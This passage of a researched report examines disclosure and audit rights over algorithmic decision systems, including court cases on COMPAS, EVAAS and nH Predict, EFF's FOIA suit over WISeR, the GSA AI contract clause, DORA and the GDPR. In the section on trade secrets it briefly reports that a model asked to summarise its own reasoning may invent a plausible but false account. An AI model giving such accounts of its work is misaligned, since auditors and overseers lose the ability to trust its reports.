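The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the scores and could argue they were wrong. His report also listed 21 questions and answers, including one about his 12 arrests, so he could correct any factual mistakes. Earlier defendants had won similar cases because judges relied on reports the defence never saw, but Loomis had the same copy as his judge.

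Checking the answers would catch a wrong arrest count, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. The judge and Loomis had the same copy only because neither could see the formula. Equal access made the hearing fairer between the two sides, but it gave the court no way to check the software.

The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Sentencing reports must also carry written warnings, the first about the formula's secrecy, according to the legal software company CloudNine.

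Wisconsin had not yet tested whether COMPAS worked on its own population, and studies elsewhere had mixed results. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study there found it reliable but its violence scale below the usual standard. The news organisation ProPublica examined about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding.

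Researchers could test the scores without the formula by comparing them with what people did later. So an operator can keep its code secret and still face a serious test of its accuracy if it releases its decisions and their outcomes. If it also withholds the outcomes, its accuracy is much harder to check.

#### The Houston teachers' case

Houston's school district paid the software company SAS to score teachers on how much their pupils' test results had improved. The district adopted the system, EVAAS, in 2012 and soon announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, Courthouse News reported. The *Amended Summary Judgment* (2017) records that SAS kept the formula and source code secret from both the teachers and the district.

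The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed its claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to give teachers with a protected right to their jobs a fair chance to contest a dismissal. A score could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code, and the teachers had no way to find out. Smith dismissed the union's other constitutional claims, including its argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching.

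The judge wrote that if a public agency uses secret algorithms that make a fair procedure impossible, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch's *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, 2017). This meant the district could lose the right to dismiss teachers based on SAS's scores even if SAS kept its code secret. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while nobody could verify them.

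The Wisconsin and Houston decisions conflict less than they seem to. Loomis could see the answers that went into his score, and his judge was supposed to weigh it against other evidence. In Houston, a low score could itself be the reason for a dismissal. Wisconsin's lower courts also have to follow *Loomis*, while the Houston opinion came from a trial court and never led to a final judgment on the procedure.

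Both cases relied on constitutional duties that bind public bodies. A patient whose private insurer uses a secret formula would normally need another legal ground, such as breach of contract.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she might not be able to pay. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to tell her.

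In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a woman had a right to a clear explanation of how a company had used her data to reach a result about her. She did not have a right to the algorithm, and the court said that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. One useful explanation would be to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. A national law cannot impose a general rule against access to trade secrets, as Austria's did.

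The Austrian customer got a stronger right than Loomis, because EU law entitled her to learn which of her data the software had used and how. But the right applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so an operator could argue that it doesn't apply when clinicians make the final decision. That argument will not always succeed, since the same court ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as the decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

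### What UnitedHealth has to reveal about nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients or their representatives are suing the insurer over nH Predict, software that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need.

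UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth both developed nH Predict and operates it, reviewing care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool and maintains that only a physician can refuse coverage on medical grounds.

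In 2025, a judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. The main question is now whether UnitedHealthcare broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) settled what the company must give the patients' lawyers:

| UnitedHealth must produce | It may withhold |
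|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| The names of those who designed, approved and introduced it | Disciplinary records of naviHealth staff who do not make recommendations about this care |
| Its internal AI Review Board's records about nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
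| Expected savings on rehabilitation and similar care from buying naviHealth | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Policies for types of facility where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |

The company may withhold the source code because the judge found it irrelevant to the contract claims, not because it is a trade secret. To win, the patients must prove that nH Predict took over decisions the insurer had promised to leave to clinicians, not that it is inaccurate. A lawsuit claiming that the software discriminated against some patients might have led to a different order. The information a court can make an operator disclose therefore depends on the legal claim, even when the software and the suspected harm are the same.

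The staff records may be particularly revealing. HEALTH CARE un-covered writes that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The order covers records on the pay, evaluations and discipline of the staff, including medical directors, who recommend how much of this care patients should get. If these staff lost pay or faced discipline for departing from the prediction, a physician's signature on a refusal would be weaker evidence of independent judgement.

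However, the documents may never show how often nH Predict is wrong. The widely quoted "90 per cent error rate" comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The judge also rejected a request for documents about whether the software met accepted medical standards, because the request was too broad.

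UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to produce everything, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) moved the deadline for some of the material to May. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. Georgetown Law lists four more scheduling orders in August and September, so these dates may have moved. Even a trial in December 2027 would start more than four years after the patients sued.

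Documents given to the patients' lawyers could remain private if the case settles, though a trial could make many of them public.

### What the public has learned about WISeR's AI

On 29 January 2026, four weeks after WISeR began, EFF asked CMS for 14 categories of records. Noble (2026), in *Freedom of Information Act Request*, asked CMS to process the request quickly because the programme was already affecting patients. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, members of Congress had also asked CMS to publish the companies' contracts and applications, and CMS declined.

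CMS acknowledged EFF's request on 14 February but missed the legal deadlines for deciding whether to speed it up (ten days) and for responding in full (20 working days). On 24 March its website still gave the expected response date as "Undetermined", according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026). By then CMS had released no records and given no substantive answer. An agency that does not answer can keep records from the public for months without having to defend an exemption.

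EFF sued the next day. The EFF case page lists the records released so far, which can be compared with the original request:

| Requested | Released |
|---|---|
| The companies' agreements with CMS | Agreements with all six companies |
| Applications to join WISeR | Applications from 66 companies, including the six that CMS chose |
| How CMS chose the companies | The guidebook for reviewers |
| How CMS calculates payments and quality scores | Payment terms in the agreements, and a data reporting guide |
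| Contracts with outside evaluators and monitors | Contracts and task orders |
| Audits, monitoring and evaluation | Status reports, CMS's letters to four companies and their replies; no completed audit listed |
| Tests of accuracy, bias, explainability and invented facts | None listed |
| Manuals and training materials for the software | None listed |

The lawsuit has revealed much more about how CMS manages the companies than about how their AI works. The training data and any safeguards against bias remain unknown. The companies' applications may describe the software, but the companies wrote them to win a place in the programme, and they cannot replace test results.

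CMS may still be looking for the missing records, may be withholding them under an exemption, or may never have had them. FOIA generally covers records an agency holds, so if a company tested its software and did not send CMS the results, the public probably cannot get them with a FOIA request. An agency therefore decides much of what journalists and patients can later request when it chooses which data to collect from its operators.

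Operators can also keep basic facts about themselves from the public. Virtix, the WISeR company in Washington, has few public records. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that the media organisation More Perfect Union had traced it through several holding companies to two private equity firms, Patient Square Capital and the Carlyle Group. More Perfect Union also concluded that Virtix was in practice the same company as CorroHealth, which helps both insurers and healthcare providers manage their revenue. CMS may have known this, but patients and doctors could not easily check whether the company refusing their requests had a conflict of interest.

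Companies have some reason to worry about FOIA disclosures, because anything CMS releases to a patient group can also reach a company that wants to win the next contract. Performant Healthcare Solutions, which reviews medical claims for insurers and government programmes, filed its own request in September 2025, and EFF's request also sought whatever CMS had given Performant.

### How strong is the trade-secret argument?

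IPWatchdog's article *Seizing the Secret Sauce* makes the vendors' case in response to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for American government agencies. A contractor may spend millions of dollars refining the prompts that make a model reliable. Prompts are hard to patent or copyright, so trade secret law is often their only protection. The system's logs may also record each step it takes, so they could serve as a manual for copying the service.

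The draft clause would give the government broad ownership of the system's output and of custom work under the contract. Vendors fear that an agency could give the logs to a cheaper competitor when the contract ends. IPWatchdog calls the clause "commercially unworkable", but also explains why the GSA wants strong rights. Even without training a model on an agency's data, a vendor could learn from usage records where the agency is struggling and what it might buy next, and would then have an unfair advantage in later bids.

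The vendors' fear is a good reason to stop an agency from giving their prompts to competitors, but a much weaker reason to stop the agency from reading them. A contract could allow the agency to use the logs to investigate decisions, forbid it from sharing them with other bidders, and leave ownership with the vendor.

The strength of the argument for secrecy also depends on what is being kept secret. A competitor that obtained an operator's source code or prompts could save years of work. Approval thresholds are less valuable, although people might exploit them. An error rate would hardly help a competitor copy the system. If an operator's software wrongly recommends refusal in 6 per cent of cases, the operator might lose customers by publishing that number, but only because they would have learned something important about the product.

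Fees fall somewhere in between, since a competitor could use them to make a lower bid. But the payment formula for the six WISeR companies is now public and the programme has continued, so public fees do not seem to make such a programme unworkable.

An operator may offer a summary of how the system reached its decision instead of the full log. The draft GSA clause would require such summaries for audits. IPWatchdog warns that a model asked to summarise its own reasoning may invent a plausible account that differs from what happened. A summary can help an auditor find the relevant part of a log, but the operator should keep the full log so that someone can check the summary against it.

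### Inspecting a secret without publishing it

In a lawsuit, a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see a document and how they may use it. The order in *United States of America et al v. Scan Health Plan et al*, a case involving a health insurer, has one level for confidential information and a stricter one for "Attorneys' Eyes Only". Orders in patent cases often add a third for source code. These orders let courts require disclosure without destroying the secret. In *United States v. Ellis*, for example, a federal court ordered Cybergenetics to show its DNA analysis code to the defence, even though the company claimed the code was a trade secret.

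Under the strictest protective orders, lawyers and their experts can read the material but their client cannot. A patient could win or lose the case without learning why the software recommended refusal. Other patients with the same problem would learn even less, because the lawyers usually cannot use the documents in another case.

Outside court, the operator and customer can appoint an independent expert to read the secret material and report only the conclusions. The expert might confirm that the prompt includes an instruction to ignore a patient's age, without revealing the rest of the prompt. The customer has to trust the expert's judgement and will not learn about problems the expert was not asked to look for. Both sides should therefore agree on the expert and the questions, and the expert should promise not to work for the operator's competitors for a time.

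Disclosing material only to a regulator, as the EU court required for disputed trade secrets, protects the company from competitors and lets the regulator check the company's claims on behalf of an affected person. This helps less if the regulator lacks the time or technical skill to examine the material. The affected person still cannot fully check the regulator's reasoning, and public-records exemptions may keep the file from everyone else. A regulator that also hired the operator, as CMS did in WISeR, may be reluctant to publicise a failure.

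In a secure review room, an expert can read the most sensitive material on an offline computer but may not copy it. Reading code this way can be slow and expensive. If a system has 100,000 lines of code and an expert can review 100 an hour, one full reading takes 1,000 hours and costs $300,000 at $300 an hour. If the system is built on a language model, the expert may also learn little from the code, because much of the system's behaviour comes from the model.

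The room is more useful if the expert can run the system there. An insurer could bring 500 invented cases, have the expert run them on the version that handles its patients, and take away only the results. The operator would keep its prompts and code secret. The insurer would learn how often the system was wrong on those cases, but not why, or whether the operator's staff would have caught the mistakes. The operator would also have to prove that the version in the room was the one it used every day. It could do this by letting the expert rerun some recent real cases and compare the results with the original decisions.

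## What must operators show the United States government when it buys AI?

An insurer has to negotiate for permission to run invented cases through its operator's system, but a standard contract clause now gives the United States government a similar right. The General Services Administration (GSA) issued the final version of its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is for contracts that supply large language models (LLMs) or systems built on them.

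GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its purchasing regulation before formally changing it. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It applies to new GSA solicitations. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that contracting officers, who manage contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts.

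### When the clause applies

The General Services Administration's AI contract clause covers a purchase only if it meets two conditions, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government must be buying a system in which the large language model (LLM) is a "material feature", and government data must go directly into the LLM or come out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that chatbots, AI agents and document tools with a built-in LLM can all qualify.

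The contract omits the clause if the LLM is only incidental to the product, or if the contractor uses the LLM only in internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses, even if those systems incidentally process government data. A contracting officer can override either exception.

The exception for internal systems could leave an agency with the fewest rights over an operator that takes over a whole decision process. Suppose an agency hires a company to assess benefit applications, and the company uses an LLM to read them. If the agency's staff log in to the system, the clause probably applies. If they receive only finished recommendations, the company could argue that the LLM is an internal tool. The agency could reply that the recommendations are output from the LLM, but it would be safer to settle the point in the contract.

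The clause would not reach the WISeR companies, because it covers GSA procurements and they signed their agreements with CMS.

### What the government can test and see

The government may run its own automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) on the system as the contractor has configured it for its users. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the service itself behaves.

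The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses, according to FedScoop. This is black-box access, so the agency would not learn why a system made a mistake or how the contractor's staff handle the cases they review by hand.

The right to test is weaker in practice if the contractor has no suitable way to connect the tests to its system. Under the first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor "must provide" tools for running them. The final version requires its best efforts to do so. A contractor that made its best efforts and failed may therefore have met its duty, so an agency would do well to run a test during the pilot, while it can still choose another supplier.

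The agency can get a summary of the steps the system recorded in an individual case, such as which documents it retrieved and which model it used. The contractor must provide this through a documented programming interface and, if the system has one, the user interface. According to Zava, the duty covers only steps that the system performs and records. If the contractor cannot yet produce a required summary when it wins the contract, it can offer an interim solution while making its best efforts to provide the summary.

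In the final text, GSA states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which limits what the agency can learn about a mistake. If a chatbot told a veteran the wrong deadline, the summary might identify the web page the chatbot used but omit the full prompt, so the agency could not tell whether the contractor's instructions caused the error.

The agency can also request documents. The March draft's list included the system's decision-making logic, known limitations and performance figures, but it covered only documents that already existed, so a contractor that had never measured its error rate would have had no figure to provide. In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the final clause, contractors must still supply documents and testing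 methods related to what the government calls "unbiased AI principles".

| What the agency wants to check | What the clause provides | Is an assurance report enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How the live system behaves | The government's own automated tests | No |
| How the system handled one case | A summary of the recorded steps | No |
| Whether subcontractors can protect government data | Attestations, security approvals, audits or certificates | Yes |
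| Whether a security incident affected government data | A report within 72 hours | No, but an equivalent report under other federal security rules can count |
| Premises, staff, source code or training data | No inspection right in the March draft or in lawyers' summaries of the final text | No |

The government can also suspend use of the LLM at any time. Under the earlier drafts, a suspension could last only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The broader right gives an agency considerable power if it has another way to do the work.

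A contractor that loses its contract for cause may have to pay the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order.

### Which suppliers have duties

The contractor must pass applicable parts of the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle government data. GSA took this list of tasks from a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency.

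The contractor must also make its best efforts to vet these companies. It can show this with attestations from the subcontractors and existing assurance material, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This material can include documents from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. A SOC 2 report would probably also count, since audit material is acceptable.

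If a model's developer never handles the government's data, as is normal on Bedrock, it might have no duties under the clause, even though it knows the most about how the model has changed. On Bedrock, AWS would have duties because it would handle the data. A contractor in this position needs a separate promise from the developer, but developers' standard terms offer little.

The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms between the government and the contractor, but it cannot change the contractor's agreement with the developer. For example, a government safety test could put the contractor in breach of OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards unless OpenAI has agreed to the test.

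### What the contractor must report

Each reporting deadline starts from a different event:

| Event | Deadline for telling the contracting officer |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans a material change, such as replacing the LLM | 30 calendar days before the change |
| The contractor identifies a change that materially worsened performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards | 7 calendar days after identifying it |
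| Another company announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the contractor receives that notice |
| A security incident may have affected government data | 72 hours after discovery, with daily updates until it is resolved |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | 72 hours after it actually knows |

After a security incident, the contractor must also fill in a federal incident form and preserve evidence for 90 days. For systems with FedRAMP approval, it can reuse a report filed under other federal security rules if the report contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time.

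These incident rules concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. A chatbot that gave 5,000 people the wrong deadline for a benefit claim would probably not trigger them if nobody had tampered with the system. The contractor might have to report the error as a change in performance, but only if the chatbot had gotten worse. If it had been wrong from the first day, the agency would have to find out through its own tests or from complaints.

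Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new one alongside the old. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency can use that time to put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Zava remarks that a buyer without its own tests gets only advance notice of the change.

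### A chatbot on another company's model

Suppose a contractor runs a chatbot that answers questions about an agency's benefits, using an LLM rented from a developer. The contractor is always the one that has to report a model change to the agency, but its deadline depends on how the change comes about.

If the contractor decides to switch models, it chooses when to do so but must give 30 days' notice. The agency should get access to both models before the switch.

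If the developer announces that it will retire the model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency. It must then make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, according to Zava. Under the clause, a contractor would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, 54 days before the retirement. That would have left time for a 30-day comparison and another 24 days to fix any problems or find another model. But OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing tools on the same day, so a contractor that used them would also have had to rebuild its tests in those weeks.

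The hardest case is a change that the developer does not announce. Suppose the developer adjusts the model, and the chatbot's answers about disability benefits become less accurate. The contractor is still responsible to the agency for the service, but its seven-day deadline starts only when it identifies the change. A contractor that never tests the chatbot may never identify the change, so it could do nothing and still comply with the deadline.

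The agency has no contract with the developer and cannot demand an explanation, but it can run its own benchmark. If it asks the chatbot the same 1,000 questions every week and the number of wrong answers rises from 40 to 80, it has good evidence that something changed, even if nobody has told it what. It can then ask the contractor for the recorded steps and suspend the service if necessary.

A better contract could close this gap by requiring the contractor to use a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, run an agreed test every week, and send the agency the results. The weekly results would also show when the contractor should have noticed a problem. Legal 500 advises contractors to write the necessary notices into their supplier agreements, since another company may be the first to learn of a change or incident.

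### Who keeps the data and the logs

The government owns its data and any custom developments made for it. Contractors keep their underlying models and anything they created before the contract or independently of it. They may not use government data to train or improve models for other purposes unless the contract expressly allows it.

The treatment of logs matters more for audits. Under the March and June drafts, the government would have owned metadata and logs. The final clause excludes them from the definition of the LLM's output, according to Mondaq. GSA thus largely accepted the argument that logs could help a competitor copy a service. The agency still gets a summary of recorded steps, but it may not be able to take the complete log with it when the contract ends.

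GSA also defined a new category, "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how an agency works or what it is planning. For instance, a thousand searches about one company might reveal an investigation even if no single search did. The test resembles one that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at a July listening session.

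When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including backups, and document the deletion. To keep evidence for later appeals, the contracting officer can order an exception in writing, or the agency can first export its data in an open format.

### How the clause changed after industry objected

| | March draft | June revision | September text |
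|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Any contract in which an LLM processes government data, with some exceptions | LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for four types of company | Duties depend on the task and on handling government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | No general ban on foreign components | Contractors must maximise use of American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
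| Logs | Government data | Government data | Excluded from the definition of output |
| Political content | Commercial efforts to keep the AI truthful and neutral | A firm duty of truthfulness and neutrality | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are resolved | Until performance problems are resolved | At any time |

The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies, but did not require the supplier to retrain the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* attributes these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over whether a developer's own restrictions could block lawful government uses. GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence in June,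 according to Crowell & Moring.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June revision of its AI clause. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, calling it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government.

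The most practical objection came from contractors that build on other companies' models, who could be required to disclose information they don't have. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the trade group Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, gives the example of a duty to state within 30 days of winning a contract whether the LLM had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, which model providers typically do not tell their customers. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a provider refuses to disclose something or change its standard terms.

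Model companies and platform companies each wanted the obligations to fall on the other. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, because companies that only provide an LLM service probably could not comply. Nvidia, which publishes open models, replied in effect that a developer may never see any government data. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

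GSA mostly followed Nvidia's approach. This makes sense for rules about handling data, since a company cannot leak data it never had. It works poorly for rules about how the AI behaves, because a developer that has never seen a government prompt can still release an update that makes the agency's chatbot worse.

GSA also exempts contractors from passing on the rules about foreign ownership and control when a model's code, data and parameters (the numbers it learned in training) are all public. The exemption does not cover models whose parameters alone are public.

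The Coalition got part of what it wanted. Several duties now require only best or reasonable efforts, and incident reports cover fewer events. But contractors may still be responsible for models they do not control, and the clause still overrides their commercial terms. The government also kept its right to test the live system, probably the most valuable right for an agency that wants to know whether the AI works.

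Civil liberties groups had a different worry, that agencies could use those tests for political ends. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. An agency could use the tests, together with its power to suspend the system, to push a supplier towards politically convenient answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw the same risk, but thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the drafts did. Publishing the test questions after use would help outsiders detect such pressure, although the agency would then need new questions for its next test.

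### The budget office's rules and two local alternatives

The clause builds on two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI and directs them to protect their data, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and make sure they can monitor a system's performance after buying it. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI and sets stricter rules for "high-impact" systems, such as those that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or access to benefits.

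Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them. If an agency cannot get the code, model or data, M-25-21 directs it to test another way, such as by sending the system queries and examining its answers. The GSA clause makes this easier by requiring contractors to help connect the government's tests. Because the memoranda bind agencies and not contractors, an agency that bought its AI without such a clause would still have to test it but might have to persuade the supplier to cooperate.

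Some state and local governments put more weight on disclosure before the purchase. California has bidders use a standard form to report any generative AI in their offers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies started by the city of San José, publishes a fact sheet on which suppliers describe a system's training data, performance and known weaknesses. A small city can use the fact sheet to compare three products without building its own benchmark. The city still needs a right to test the system if it wants to check the supplier's answers.

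## Which audit rights does the law impose whatever the contract says?

Small cities and most private customers have to bargain with their suppliers for the right to test an AI product. But EU law bars banks and insurers from outsourcing an important function to a technology company unless the contract lets them inspect the company. Other laws give customers less access, or give it to a regulator instead.

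### EU financial rules

Outside suppliers are common in finance. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by two British regulators in which about a third of the AI uses that financial firms reported were implemented by another company.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and 17 other kinds of financial business. It requires these firms to include certain terms, such as an audit clause, in their contracts with suppliers. A bank that signs without them breaks the law, but DORA alone probably doesn't give it the right to inspect the supplier. The requirement still helps the bank negotiate, because it can tell the supplier that it isn't allowed to sign without an audit clause.

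Two definitions in DORA's official text (on EUR-Lex) determine whether it covers an AI service. One is "ICT service", which means a digital or data service that a supplier provides through computer systems on an ongoing basis. A credit-scoring service that answers a bank's requests every day easily fits this definition, but the work of a consultant who builds one model and hands it over might not.

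The strongest audit rights apply only if the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if performing it poorly would materially harm the firm's compliance with financial law. Deciding most of a bank's consumer loans would probably qualify, while giving out branch opening hours through a chatbot would not. Harm to individual customers is not a separate test, so a tool that wrongly refused 50 applicants a year could fall outside the definition if the bank could easily manage without it.

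| Terms in every contract for an ICT service | Additional terms for critical or important functions |
|---|---|
| A full description of the service, and whether the supplier may subcontract critical work | Precise performance targets |
| Where the supplier will provide the service and keep the data | Access, inspection and audit by the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator |
| Help after an incident, free or at a price fixed in advance | Notice of any development that could materially affect the service |
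| Full cooperation with the firm's regulators | Participation in simulated cyberattacks, where the firm has to run them |
| Rights to end the contract | A transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves elsewhere |

The access must be "unrestricted", and no other contract or company policy may limit it. The yearly data protection audit in most developers' standard terms would therefore not be enough for an operator that handles a bank's critical function.

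These rights have some limits. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. According to a question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, unrestricted access also seems to contradict a national law on communications services. A financial firm with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover can agree to leave the inspections to an independent third party, even though the supplier appoints it.

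DORA includes audits in a broader right to monitor the supplier's performance, which can cover the quality of an AI system. Service contracts typically set targets for availability and response times, and a bank can add one for accuracy. Suppose the contract allows an AI tool to misread at most 2 per cent of payslips. The bank's auditor could submit 1,000 payslips with known contents, and 35 errors would be strong evidence of a breach. Without the accuracy target, the bank would find it harder to prove that the same 35 errors breached the contract.

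#### Pooled audits and assurance reports

A supplementary European Commission regulation sets detailed rules for contracts covering critical functions. Its audit rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, cover access to information, inspections, audits and tests of the supplier's technology. A bank can use its own auditors or appoint outside ones. Where appropriate, it can also join other firms in pooled audits and tests, though AI developers' standard terms make this difficult.

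A bank may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but it may not rely on them alone over time. It has to check that a report covers the systems that matter to it, and it must keep the right to request a wider report and to carry out its own audit. A SOC 2 report can therefore reduce the number of inspections a bank needs, but the bank cannot accept the report in place of its right to inspect.

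For technically complex services, DORA requires the bank to verify that its auditors have the necessary skills. An expert in data centre security who has never tested a credit model would not have the skills needed to audit the model's decisions.

#### Subcontractors and cloud companies

Before signing a contract, a bank must assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it or its regulator from monitoring the function. A further regulation, from 2025, requires subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical function to give the bank and its regulators the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the main supplier does.

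An operator whose credit tool depends on a rented model may therefore need the hosting platform, and possibly the developer, to accept inspections that their standard terms don't include. The large cloud companies have separate terms for financial customers. An operator that can't get such terms from its model's developer may have to choose another model or give up the bank as a customer.

European supervisors also oversee the technology companies on which the financial sector depends most. In November 2025 they designated 19 of them, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer assesses how each company manages technology risk, including its security, continuity, testing and audits. A bank benefits from this work but cannot direct it, and the overseer is not responsible for checking whether one customer's credit tool rejects the right applicants.

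### Article 28 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection law gives a narrower right to far more customers. Article 28 covers organisations of any size, in any industry, that have another company process personal data on their behalf. The customer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the other company is the "processor". Their contract must require the processor to:

- follow the customer's documented instructions and keep the data confidential and secure;
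- get the customer's authorisation before using subcontractors, and bind them to the same data protection duties;
- help the customer with security, breach notices and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the customer chooses;
- provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with Article 28, and allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the customer or its auditor.

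The audit right covers only the processor's duties under Article 28 of the GDPR. Like the audit clauses in developers' standard terms, it therefore applies to how data is handled, not to the quality of the model's decisions. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but that duty falls on the customer, and a model can still make a bad prediction from accurate data.

Impact assessments can give the customer some insight into the model. Article 35 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex) requires one before an organisation starts systematic automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. A bank could therefore ask its vendor which data goes into a credit score and what the vendor does to prevent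 discrimination.

The nature of the operator's work and the information it has limit how much help it must give. If nobody has measured the error rate for older applicants, Article 28 does not clearly require the operator to measure it. Article 28 also does not give the bank a right to run 1,000 invented applications through the system.

The right also depends on the operator's role. A credit agency that uses its own database and methods to score people for many lenders is usually a controller. A bank that buys those scores then has no audit right under Article 28, though it can negotiate one. The applicants keep their rights against the agency, including the right to an explanation, which the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling confirmed.

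Data protection authorities have more power than customers. They can order controllers and processors to hand over information and can get access to their premises and equipment. But an authority chooses its own cases, so a customer cannot make it inspect a vendor.

### The EU AI Act

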